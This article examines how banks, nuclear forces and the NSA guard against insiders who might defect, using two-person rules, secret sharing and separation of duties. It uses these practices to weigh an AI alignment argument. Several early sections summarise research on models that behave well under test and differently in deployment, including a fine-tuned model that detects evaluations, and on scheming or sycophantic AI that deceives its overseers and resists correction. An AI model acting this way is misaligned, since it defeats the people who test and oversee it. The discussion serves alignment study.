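# Adversarial assumptions about human insiders in high-stakes institutions

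## Why trusted humans matter to the debate over AI alignment standards

Banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear forces depend on people they have vetted, trained and decided to trust, but they write some of their procedures as though any one of those people might turn on them. A bank may require a second employee to release a large payment entered by the first, and American missile crews work in pairs so that no officer can launch alone. An insider is a person with authorised access to an institution's assets, systems or decisions. Defection is the deliberate use of that access against the institution, whether from greed, ideology, grievance, illness or coercion. A procedure rests on an adversarial assumption when its designers intend it to keep working even if some trusted insiders defect, whether or not they expect any particular insider to do so.

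Researchers now cite these habits in a debate over how much evidence of alignment a developer needs before relying on a powerful AI model. A model is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developers intended. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its behaviour scores well, and developers can test the result far more easily than they can explain it. A model that behaves well in every test may be aligned, or it may behave well for some other reason and act differently later. One response is to accept a training method only if it would be safe even with the worst model that the tests fail to rule out. Critics find this standard absurd because it would also rule out trusting any human.

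### The argument in four steps

The critics' reply is a reductio, an argument that rejects a claim by showing that it leads to an absurd result. Spelled out, the argument from trusted humans runs as follows:

1. If a method must be safe against every model consistent with the behaviour observed, no method passes.
2. The same standard would bar trusting any person, since a patient traitor behaves like a loyal employee until the day of the betrayal.
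3. We rightly trust people with grave responsibilities although they do not meet that standard.
4. So the standard is wrong.

This wording is a reconstruction. People complain in online discussions, usually in a sentence or two, that worries about deceptive models would count against humans too. Parts of the argument also appear in longer essays, where they serve other purposes.

A passage by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose comes close to premise 3. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on brain-like principles, quotes it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Pope and Belrose write that adults shape children with crude tools, such as role models, rewards and punishments, and that these work strikingly well, since most people turn out reasonably pro-social. They add that human alignment is "highly imperfect" and that many people are selfish when they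 can get away with it. They draw a conclusion about how hard AI is to control, but do not say which safety standard to adopt. Byrnes credits the good results to evolution, which gave people social instincts that upbringing merely works on. If he is right, those results carry over to AI only to the extent that developers can supply something equivalent to those instincts.

Byrnes returned to the subject in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue about artificial superintelligence. Its fictional optimist points out that nearly all the minds anyone has met, human or language model, are not ruthless. The argument from trusted humans does not depend on this claim about what to expect of a mind. Even if one employee in a hundred were a traitor and no test showed which, employers would still hire people, and those employees would still serve as the reductio's example.

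Other comparisons with people concern values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considers it a close choice between the values that the model Claude 3 Opus would reach on ideal reflection and those of a median human. An employer deciding whom to trust has a different difficulty, because nobody can inspect the candidates' values directly.

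### What good behaviour leaves open

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives that difficulty a formal statement. Let $\theta$ be a complete description of how a model would behave in every possible interaction. A testing regime $E$ covers only finitely many interactions, and each description assigns a probability $P_\theta(D)$ to every record $D$ that the tests could produce. Two descriptions are behaviourally indistinguishable under $E$ if

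$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every } D.$$

The theorem assumes that testing is finite, that models can adjust their behaviour to a signal that correlates with being under test, and that there are two descriptions that agree on everything tested but diverge elsewhere. It follows that no test within the regime can tell those two descriptions apart. The proof takes a few lines because this conclusion follows almost entirely from the last assumption.

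That assumption needs support, and Santos-Grueiro offers two illustrations of it. The first is a toy world in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but half the layouts in deployment lack them. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another has learned to steer by the guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. A third treats dense guardrails as a sign to take the safe path, and takes a risky shortcut when they are sparse. All three stay safe in the tests. The second is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned so that it complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when an equivalent prompt did not. This proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

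The paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour can shift between testing and use. Let $I$ be the amount of information that the model's surroundings give it about which of the two it is in, and let $V$ be the largest difference in the probability of any action between them. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If testing and use are equally likely beforehand, a signal that fully reveals which one is happening carries about 0.69 nats, the natural unit of information. If the signal carries only 0.005 nats, no action can be more than ten percentage points likelier in use than in testing. That limit constrains an employee who pads an expense claim every week, which is one reason to make audits hard to recognise. It is nearly useless against someone who means to act only once. Holding the gap to one in a million would require the information to fall below about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ nats.

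None of this fully establishes premise 1. The theorem covers only behavioural evidence. Santos-Grueiro allows that evidence from inside a model might distinguish between candidates that behave alike, though no one has yet shown which internal features would amount to robust alignment.

The closest match to the standard that premise 1 attacks is in Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021). Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists correction, and he looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a "plausible story" that ends in egregious misalignment. One such story is enough to reject a method, however unlikely the story is. Christiano reports that many people think the task is impossible because any algorithm will surely go wrong under some conditions, but he estimates a 25–50% chance of finding a method that meets this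 standard.

The word "plausible" does limit the standard, however. In one of Christiano's failure stories, a model simulates the physical world in fine detail, including the computer it is running on. No computer can do that, so the story was implausible as told, although a less extreme version remained plausible. Christiano does not expect a proof of safety, only convincing arguments and some years in which people look for a failure and find none. He offers the standard as a way to choose what to research, not as a condition that every model must meet before release.

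### Candidates who look alike

Premise 2 requires that loyal and disloyal people look the same to whoever must choose between them. Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* gives the best-known illustration of this problem. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to ask for help. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. The child has no résumés or references to go on, and can judge applicants only by whatever interview or work trial he or she can devise. Some applicants are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of an instruction, or Schemers, who want the money and power for their own purposes.

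Cotra considers several tests the child might use to choose an adult to run the company. Asking candidates to explain their strategies fails because the child cannot tell a good strategy from one that sounds good. Picking the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own yields either someone who runs the company as an eight-year-old would or a Schemer pretending to. A long trial with temporary control looks more promising, but a Schemer has a strong incentive to behave well until it ends. By the time the child grows up and sees the mistake, the money and the power to fix it may be gone.

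In the analogy, the child stands for the people training a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for training. Cotra means it as a warning about AI, but the argument from trusted humans uses it to reply that adults also hire other adults largely on outward behaviour and do not conclude that hiring is impossible. The patient traitor is still a realistic figure, since, as Byrnes remarks in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it.

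Still, the child heir lacks nearly all of an ordinary employer's protections. The child cannot judge the work or check a candidate's past, gives one person control of everything at once, and has no board or auditor to step in. Most people would think a real company reckless if it hired its chief executive this way, even if the executive turned out to be a Saint.

### Trusting a person and trusting an arrangement

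People disagree about whether humans deserve the trust they get. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind likens using AI for alignment research to hiring staff. A manager wants the most competent people available and accepts certain risks, such as hiring someone whose work looks good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it. Shah grants that the risks are more severe with AI. A respondent asks readers to imagine that the new employee arrives as ten thousand copies, each thinking fifty times faster than everyone else, and that the founders intend to hand the organisation over to them one day.

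That respondent thinks current models cheat and bluff more than human staff do. Another contributor to rohinmshah's thread objects that this overrates human staff, since candidates rehearse for interviews, senior staff tell their bosses what they want to hear, and employees bluff their managers but take care not to get caught. This contributor says organisations already have "imperfect solutions" to these problems. A reply argues that things are not fine with humans either, since growing nonprofits commonly drift away from their founding missions. Neither side has much trust in unsupervised employees, but they disagree about whether the existing remedies are good enough and whether they would work for AI.

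The remedies matter because "trust" in premise 3 can mean two things. In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier separates interpersonal trust, which is confidence in someone's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers will behave predictably. Interpersonal trust depends on morals and reputation, while social trust depends on laws and security technology. An airline passenger knows nothing about the pilot's character but trusts the airline to provide trained and rested pilots. Schneier thinks it is good enough for most of daily life that most people are trustworthy most of the time.

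If premise 3 refers to interpersonal trust, it describes friends and some small firms. If it refers to social trust, the passenger is relying on licensing, medical checks, a second pilot and an accident investigator as well as the pilot, whose good behaviour is only part of the evidence. The human safeguards bear on the argument because they show what people rely on when they say they trust someone with a grave responsibility.

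### Supposing every man a knave

David Hume stated the principle behind many such arrangements in his essay "Of the Independency of Parliament" (1741). He wrote that political writers, when designing the checks of a constitution, hold that every man ought to be "supposed a knave", with no end but private interest. Hume endorsed the maxim but found it odd that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He argued that this was partly because honour restrains people less when they act in a party, since each can count on his own side's approval. He added that an assembly decides by majority, so if self-interest sways the larger number, the assembly acts as though it had no honest members.

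Hume's remark distinguishes a design assumption from a belief about a person. A bank that requires two signatures is not accusing anyone, just as an engineer who designs a bridge to hold a convoy of lorries is not predicting that one will cross. An employee's thirty years without misconduct do not show that the second signature is a mistake, because they are evidence about that employee, and the rule has to suit anyone who might hold the post.

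Designers who assume that insiders are knaves still have to decide how many knaves to plan for and how capable they are. A bounded adversary is an assumed opponent with stated limits, such as one insider acting alone, or at most two of five key-holders. No institution can guard against the defection of its whole staff, so every workable rule of this kind has a limit, whether or not it is written down. Christiano's "plausible story" sets a looser limit on the failures that a training method must withstand, and Premise 1 sets none.

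Many of the same controls also catch honest mistakes. A second clerk who rechecks a payment will find a mistyped account number as well as a theft, which makes the control easier to justify and less insulting to work under. It also makes the control's record harder to interpret. A thief may wait until the checker is on holiday or choose the transaction the checker understands least, while mistakes happen regardless of who is checking. A control can therefore catch errors for years without ever being tested by a defector. Two of the agents in the lava world have matching test scores, but without guardrails one blunders and the other exploits their absence. One of Cotra's Sycophants could ruin the company without plotting to, by faithfully carrying out a terrible strategy.

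Assurance is the strength of the evidence and safeguards that justify relying on a person or system. Vetting and a good record increase it, as does a lock that needs two keys. How institutions treat trusted people can be interpreted in two ways, depending on how much of the assurance comes from evidence about the person and how much comes from safeguards.

On one reading, the practice refutes premise 3. Where the possible harm is greatest, institutions let no individual act unchecked, however well that person has behaved. The supposedly absurd result, that no single person is trustworthy enough, is their standing policy.

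The other reading is that the assurance demanded should rise with the stakes and fall with reversibility, the degree to which people can undo a harm or compensate for it once they discover it. A shop trusts a new cashier with the till after a short interview because it can lose at most a day's takings. Premise 3 would then hold for all but a few jobs, and the dispute about AI would depend on which jobs a given model is doing.

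Both readings depend on the safeguards working. If officers routinely lend each other their keys, the institution is relying on individual loyalty, whatever its rulebook requires, and premise 3 still stands.

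## Two-person rules and shared keys

A two-person rule allows an action or access only when two authorised people take part. It fails if one person borrows the other's key, or if the second person is present but not paying attention. Anyone writing such a rule has to decide what it protects, which part of the access each person holds, what each must check, and what stops one from acting for both.

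A modern safe-deposit box is a simple case. The lock needs two keys, one held by the customer and one by the bank, so neither can open the box alone without first getting the other's key. The attendant checks that the visitor is the customer, and the customer watches to make sure the attendant takes nothing. The customer has good reason to stay alert because the property is theirs.

Two colleagues guarding their employer's property have less reason to watch each other. Casinos deal with this partly by pairing people who don't work together. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) reports that staff from separate parts of a casino must agree before cash or chips move, and that a cashier may have to count money in front of an official from the state gaming commission.

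Pedersen, who wrote this history at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, distinguishes engineered safeguards from human ones. An engineered safeguard is a device that makes it hard or impossible for one person to act alone, such as a vault with two combination locks. A human safeguard is a procedure that works only while people follow it. The Titan II, an American nuclear missile, had an engineered safeguard that allowed a launch only if officers turned two keys at the same time. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, cites an account that the switches were too far apart for one person to turn both, so an officer who stole a colleague's key would still have needed another person's help.

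### From gold safes to missile silos

Pedersen found a version of the two-person rule on a Victorian railway, though writers often trace the rule to the Cold War. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company carried gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris in safes that each had two different locks. The company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone, where the gold went aboard a ship, so nobody on the train should have been able to open a safe. When officials weighed the boxes in Boulogne, one was about forty pounds lighter than it had been in London and the other two were slightly heavier.

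Sixteen months later, a career criminal confessed in order to take revenge on an accomplice. A railway employee had given him a wax impression of the London key. He had made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which another employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. The locks had worked as designed, but the company had not kept the keys secure.

Pedersen also mentions an account from 1859 in which the company gave both keys to each of three people: an agent in London, an agent in Folkestone and the ship's captain. If that account is right, any of the three could have opened a safe alone, and the second lock would only have meant that a thief had to copy one more key.

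American safe-deposit companies adopted the rule as a result of lawsuits. In an 1878 Pennsylvania case, someone had entered the vault, opened the box of a customer named Pollock with a key, and taken its contents. The vault stood open during business hours and Pollock's key was enough to open the box, so the company's own key was needed only after closing time. The court held that the company had failed to take ordinary care.

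In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys, sometimes with the customer out of sight. It blamed the attendants' courtesy or the customers' laziness. The committee recommended that companies never keep a key to a rented box, that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed the vault, and that a second person confirm the hour set on a time lock. Pedersen thinks the committee was mainly concerned about liability. A company that could not open a box alone could better defend itself against a customer who claimed that something was missing. By 1914 an Illinois company was telling the courts that its boxes opened only by "the joint act of the customer and the Company".

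Pedersen found no evidence of how the practice spread between 1914 and 1962, when President Kennedy ordered better controls on American nuclear weapons in Europe. He suggests that other industries copied the banks, which is plausible, but he cites no document in which a weapons designer or a general mentions a bank vault. People guarding something valuable could easily have thought of a second lock themselves.

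The US Air Force, quoted by Wellerstein, says the two-person rule ensures that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", which covers mistakes as well as sabotage. A device can check a single act such as turning a launch key, but maintaining a warhead involves many acts, and no lock can distinguish a proper repair from tampering. For this work the Air Force relies on no-lone zones, areas that nobody may enter without a second authorised person.

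Pedersen lists five conditions, beyond being present, that each person working on the weapons must meet. He or she must be certified under a reliability programme, know the task, be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act quickly, have completed training in nuclear surety (the measures that keep the weapons safe, secure and under authorised control), and have been assigned to the job. The ability to detect a wrong act makes the second person useful, since a companion who doesn't understand the equipment could watch someone sabotage it and notice nothing. Pedersen did not find this detection requirement in a 1979 report, sponsored by a navy weapons centre, that listed a "two-man rule" for access to nuclear material.

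Even an expert can stop watching a partner closely, particularly after months of working with the same reliable colleague. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that team members switch partners to reduce complacency.

### The NSA's rule for system administrators

A two-person rule is harder to apply to computer administration than to a missile launch. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a vast number of documents about its surveillance programmes. That June the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency was preparing a two-person rule for administrators. In the hearing transcript, *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*, Alexander explains that an administrator runs part of a network and sets the conditions on it, including the auditing. A dishonest administrator may therefore be able to take files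 and tamper with the records that would reveal the theft.

Alexander announced at a security conference in July that two administrators would have to work simultaneously to reach key information, as Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, adds that server rooms would stay locked to anyone without a partner, and that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. He called the measure effective but expensive, and easy to adopt while the NSA worked out what else it needed. The US Navy had already put its encryption keys under two-person control after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union.

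Three years later the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had only partly introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general still listed the two-person controls as not properly implemented, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) lists the same shortcoming.

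Eight years after the announcement, the NSA could not show that two people controlled every room where the rule applied. Where they did not, the agency still relied to some extent on the loyalty of whoever had access. These findings do not mean that another insider exploited the gap, and the NSA had introduced dozens of other measures by then.

A locked room also does little to control what an administrator types. Pedersen describes a research system that addresses this problem, ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), designed by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators separately make the same change on cloned copies of a computer system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. This demands more of the second administrator than approving a colleague's work, which a busy person can do without reading it. The researchers asked users to plant a back door, a hidden way to get in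 later. The users all chose different methods and places, so ISE-T caught every one. The trial tested only people acting separately. Two administrators who agreed on a back door beforehand could each enter it and pass the check.

### How many must defect, and how many can refuse

Many institutions have more than two key-holders. In a *k*-of-*n* rule, *n* people hold keys and any *k* of them can act. Misuse then requires at least *k* holders to defect. A legitimate action fails if at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders refuse, are ill, can't be reached or have lost their keys, because fewer than *k* remain.

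Suppose that each holder independently defects with probability $p$ and refuses with probability $q$ on a given occasion. Then

$$P(\text{misuse}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

$$P(\text{blocked}) = \sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

Set both probabilities at 0.001, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. Under a 2-of-2 rule, both holders must defect for misuse to occur, which has probability $0.001^2 = 0.000001$. One refusal is enough to block a legitimate action, so the probability of that is $1 - 0.999^2 = 0.001999$. Under a 2-of-3 rule, misuse and blocking each take at least two people, and each has probability

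$$3(0.001)^2(0.999) + (0.001)^3 = 0.000002998.$$

| Rule | Misuse, per million occasions | Blocked, per million occasions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 1,999 |
| 2 of 3 | about 3 | about 3 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.001 | 2,997 |

Requiring a second key-holder makes misuse a thousand times rarer but roughly doubles the chance of being locked out. Adding a spare third holder, so that any two of the three can act, removes nearly all of that lockout risk. It also makes misuse three times as likely as under 2-of-2, because three pairs could now conspire. With ten holders, any two of whom can act, there are 45 pairs, and the chance of misuse rises to about 45 in a million.

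These figures depend heavily on the holders' independence, which fails if they conspire or if robbers threaten both of them, as in the Brink's-Mat robbery of 1983 and the Northern Bank robbery of 2004.

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research locked itself out of the results of its own online election. It had divided the key among three trustees and had to void the vote when one of them lost his part, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to decide the result or read individual votes, according to the association's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers seem to have feared collusion much more than locking themselves out. The association then decided to move to a 2-of-3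 system, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). This will allow a count to proceed when one key is lost, but it will also allow two dishonest trustees to collude.

Requiring several people to approve a launch lets any one of them stop a mistaken one. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, and its captain, believing that war had begun, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, recounts that three senior officers had to agree and that one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The same rule would have let a single officer block a properly authorised launch, so designers have to decide whether they fear a mistaken launch more than a blocked valid one.

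### Splitting a secret

A physical lock can need two keys, but many important secrets are numbers, such as a password or an encryption key. An institution can split such a secret between two people by giving them random-looking numbers that add up to it. Neither number helps without the other, but losing either means losing the secret. Cutting the secret in half is less secure, because someone who holds three digits of a six-digit code has only a thousand possibilities left to try instead of a million.

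In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found ways to let any *k* of *n* people recover a secret while *k* − 1 of them learn nothing. Shamir's method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer, the person who sets up the scheme, picks a slope at random, say 3, and forms

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}.$$

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are $f(1) = 10$, $f(2) = 13 - 11 = 2$ and $f(3) = 16 - 11 = 5$. The secret is $f(0)$, which nobody receives.

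Any two holders can find the secret. From the first share to the second, the value changes from 10 to 2. That is a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11, in one step, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from $x = 1$ to $x = 0$ gives 10 − 3 = 7. From the second share to the third, the value rises from 2 to 5, so the slope is again 3, and going back two steps from $x = 2$ gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. From the first share to the third, the value changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

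One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line passes through 10 at $x = 1$. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on, with one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Since the dealer chose the slope at random from all eleven values, including zero, every secret remains as likely as it was before, and more computing power wouldn't help the holder find the right one.

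For a larger threshold, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which any *k* points determine. *Mission Impossible* (2021), a paper on securing master keys, describes Shamir's suggestion to set $n = 2k - 1$. The holders can then recover the key even after losing *k* − 1 shares, and a thief who steals *k* − 1 shares learns nothing about it. The 2-of-3 rule fits this pattern, so its two entries in the table are equal.

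The holders can have unequal powers. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives a hypothetical example in which Britain wants a weapon to be usable after the prime minister's assassination by any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals. The unlocking code is a point on an axis in three-dimensional space. The dealer draws a random line through that point and gives each minister a point on the line, then draws a random plane containing the line and gives each general a point on the plane. Two ministers can reconstruct the line, and three generals, or two generals and a minister, can reconstruct the plane. Each group then finds the code where its line or plane meets the axis.

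*Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) suggests a simpler way to favour senior people, which is to give them extra shares. But the threshold is a number of shares, not people, so a director who holds two shares in a scheme that requires three needs only one accomplice.

Ordinary office rules can also concentrate shares with one person. *Nuclear Command and Control* warns against letting a commander's death leave a deputy with both halves of a key, or letting a bank's delegation rules give one person both keys. Even when the shares stay separate, the dealer knows the secret at the start, and whoever controls the computer that recombines the shares may learn it at the end.

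### The number of defectors a rule can survive

Each of these schemes assumes a bounded adversary, with fewer than *k* defectors. An ordinary two-person rule assumes that at most one of the pair will defect. Lyman (2013), in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*, argues for such a rule at American plants that handle weapon-usable material, but grants that it cannot fully protect against a conspiracy of two or more. He thinks it would still make a conspiracy harder for a small group, which would have to arrange for its members to be on duty together.

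Russia plans for a larger conspiracy than the United States does. William Moon, who managed American cooperation with the Russian unit that guards nuclear warheads, describes the difference in *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability*. American practice required two people, but the Russians required three for any operation on a warhead, with a supervisor watching the two who did the work. If those two conspire, an honest supervisor can still catch them. To prevent collusion, the Russians also insisted on bulletproof glass between railcar crews and site guards as they exchanged custody papers, even though both groups had the same clearances.

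Moon gives no evidence that three people have stopped a theft that two would have allowed. A supervisor may also be able to order subordinates to look away, and then the third person adds less protection than the formula predicts. The formula gives the added safety of a higher threshold for a given chance of defection, but the institution has to estimate that chance from what it knows about its staff.

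## Separation of duties and financial controls

Separation of duties means splitting the steps of a transaction so that no one person can both commit a fraud and conceal it. A dishonest employee may still manage to take money, but a record that someone else keeps should then show a discrepancy. Companies usually divide the work this way because those that pay thousands of invoices a month cannot have two people carry out each payment together, the way missile officers turn their keys.

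### One payment in four steps

Suppose a water company buys a pump for £18,000, and a storekeeper signs for the delivery. The station manager compares the invoice with the order and the signed delivery note, then authorises payment. A cashier has custody of the funds but can send money from the company's bank account only against an authorised invoice. A bookkeeper records the payment in the ledger and keeps the list of suppliers and their bank details. At the end of the month an accountant reconciles the ledger with the bank's statement, the delivery notes and the suppliers' statements, and asks about any difference.

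Merging any two of these four duties opens the way to a fraud that neither person could easily have hidden alone.

| Duties in one person's hands | Fraud that becomes possible | What may still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and custody | Approve an invented invoice and send the money, with nobody asking for a delivery note | The accountant finds a payment with no delivery behind it |
| Authorisation and recording | Add a sham supplier to the list, approve its invoice and enter it as routine repairs, so that the cashier pays in good faith | The accountant looks for the delivery note |
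| Authorisation and reconciliation | Approve a genuine invoice twice, pocket the supplier's refund and mark the duplicate as resolved | The cashier or bookkeeper remembers the first payment |
| Custody and recording | Send the £18,000 to a private account and enter it in the ledger as paid to the pump's maker | The bank statement names a different payee |
| Custody and reconciliation | Transfer money out with no invoice at all, then report that the bank balance agrees with the ledger | Anyone else reads the bank statement |
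| Recording and reconciliation | Replace the supplier's bank details with private ones, let the cashier pay, and mark the debt as settled | The supplier asks for its money |

The pump's maker will complain if its £18,000 doesn't arrive, no matter who controls the ledger. If the supplier is a sham, no outsider has a reason to complain, so the company depends on its own staff to notice that no pump came.

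Missile officers turn their keys together, whereas the people who handle a company's invoices do different tasks, days or weeks apart, and may never meet. The accountant may discover a theft only after the money is gone. A missile can't be recalled after launch, but a company can often survive the delay and recover some of the loss.

Separation of duties doesn't require one colleague to watch another. A storekeeper counts pumps because the station needs them, and the count exposes a false invoice even if the storekeeper suspects no one. But nobody sees the whole transaction, so each person may assume that someone else has checked it. Firms often add a second approver for payments above a set sum.

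### Rules that a computer can enforce

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned these bookkeeping habits into rules for computers. Military computer security at the time focused on who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about whether their records are correct, and therefore about who can change them and how.

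In the Clark-Wilson model, nobody edits a protected record directly. Staff can change it only by running a program that somebody has certified, which Clark and Wilson called a well-formed transaction. Let $B$ be the company's bank balance and $D$ its debt to suppliers. A payment of $x$ must reduce both by the same amount, so that

$$(B - x) - (D - x) = B - D.$$

A program that reduced the bank balance but left the debt unchanged would break this rule, and the certifier should reject it. Other certified programs test whether the records as a whole are consistent. Each transaction also adds an entry to a log, and no program can delete earlier entries.

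The computer keeps a list of which programs each user may run and which records the user may change with each program. The cashier might be allowed to run the payment program on the bank account but not to correct the ledger. Somebody must certify this list too, by checking that no user's permissions together allow one of the frauds in the table.

Under the model, whoever certifies a program may not run it. Without that rule, administrators could grant themselves the cashier's permissions and remove them afterwards. Keith Alexander described a similar problem to Congress after Snowden's leaks. The computer enforces the list of permissions but cannot check whether it is sensible, so the model still relies on the certifier's judgement.

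Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Under static separation, no one may hold two conflicting duties, so a person who approves invoices cannot enter them. Under dynamic separation, the same person may enter some invoices and approve others, but may never do both for the same invoice. If Ann, Bola and Chris share the work and only Ann can approve invoices, payments stop when she falls ill. Under a dynamic rule, any two of them can keep payments going by approving each other's entries.

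An auditor can check a static rule by reading a list of permissions, but a dynamic rule requires the computer to record who did what to each invoice. A dynamic rule also requires a careful definition of a single transaction. If Ann can add a fake company to the supplier list and then approve an invoice that Bola innocently enters for it, the definition is too narrow, because it treats two steps of the same fraud as separate transactions.

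Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, give an example of a dynamic rule from commercial practice that could not be implemented with the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers alone. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and judged its policy, which included separation of duties, to be sensible, though it met neither the military criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules. A firm can apparently protect its payments well without following Clark and Wilson's model, the best known for this purpose.

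### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of losses that one trader in Singapore had hidden. The official account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, presented its findings to the House of Commons the day it was published (Hansard, 1995).

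Barings had authorised the trader, Nick Leeson, to exploit small price differences between near-identical contracts on the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Buying on one exchange while selling on the other carries little risk. Leeson instead made large bets on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds, and on the share market staying calm. As general manager, he ran both the trading and the back office, which processes the paperwork for each trade. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the inquiry, this allowed him to trade without authority and then alter the number and details of the trades reported to London.

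A trader who wants to hide a loss has to record it where nobody will look and find the cash to pay for it. Leeson recorded his in account 88888, which he opened on 3 July 1992. The National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*, a history based largely on Singapore's own official investigation, says the account was meant to hold mistakes by inexperienced staff. The cumulative loss had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994.

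Barings in London sent Leeson most of his cash without independently checking his requests or trying to match them to known trades. Managers generally believed that they were lending to clients, but never asked why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million. According to Hansard, the inquiry found that if they had examined the supporting information, they would have discovered that it was meaningless. Leeson could not draw on London's money himself, but this separation of duties failed because the people with custody of the money accepted his explanation.

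In the summer of 1994 Barings' internal auditors noticed Leeson's double role and recommended taking the back office away from him. Accounts of what followed differ. In *2020 hindsight*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Dubow (2020) writes that nobody checked when managers in Singapore reported that the arrangement had ended. The National Library Board reports that the bank kept Leeson in place because of his experience and the profits he seemed to be making. In both accounts he continued to control trading and the back office.

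Leeson's apparent success probably discouraged questions. His business appeared to earn about a tenth of the group's profit in 1994, and Dubow says that looking too closely at a star earner can damage a career. When an auditor found a discrepancy in the Singapore accounts in January 1995, Leeson invented a trade with an American firm to explain it and produced a doctored payment statement.

An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January and Japanese shares fell, but Leeson increased his bets. In early February he briefly recovered the year's losses, but then every market he was betting on moved against him. On 23 February a settlements clerk on secondment from London asked him about another discrepancy. Leeson said he had to visit his wife in hospital, left the office and fled the country that night. His colleagues found account 88888 the next day.

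The loss was £827 million when Barings failed, and £927 million including the costs of closing out the trader's positions. The bank had recorded capital of only about £350 million at the end of 1994. The Reserve Bank of Australia judges that Barings might have survived if someone had found the loss then, four months after the internal audit. A quarter of the eventual gross loss came on a single day, so a check every few months could easily have come too late.

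The Board could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he acted alone. He declined to cooperate with its inquiry, and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore. Among the external auditors, Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore office had considered the subsidiary's controls satisfactory in 1994. An English court later found that Deloitte & Touche in Singapore had been negligent in its audits for 1992 and 1993, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*. The court did not hold the firm liable for losses after April 1994, and it reduced the damages because the company had contributed to its own loss.

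### Leave, rotation and surprise audits

Mandatory holidays can expose frauds that need daily attention. A clerk who steals a payment from customer A can credit A's account with the next payment from customer B, then cover B's shortfall with money from customer C, and so on. If the clerk has to take two weeks off and a colleague opens the post, nobody covers the next shortfall, and a customer asks why a paid bill is still outstanding. The rule works only if somebody else does the job, because a clerk who keeps logging in from a hotel, or who returns to an untouched pile of work, can continue the fraud.

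Job rotation has a similar effect and lasts longer, though the organisation loses some of the experience of the person it moves. Neither method helps much against a single large theft by someone who plans to disappear.

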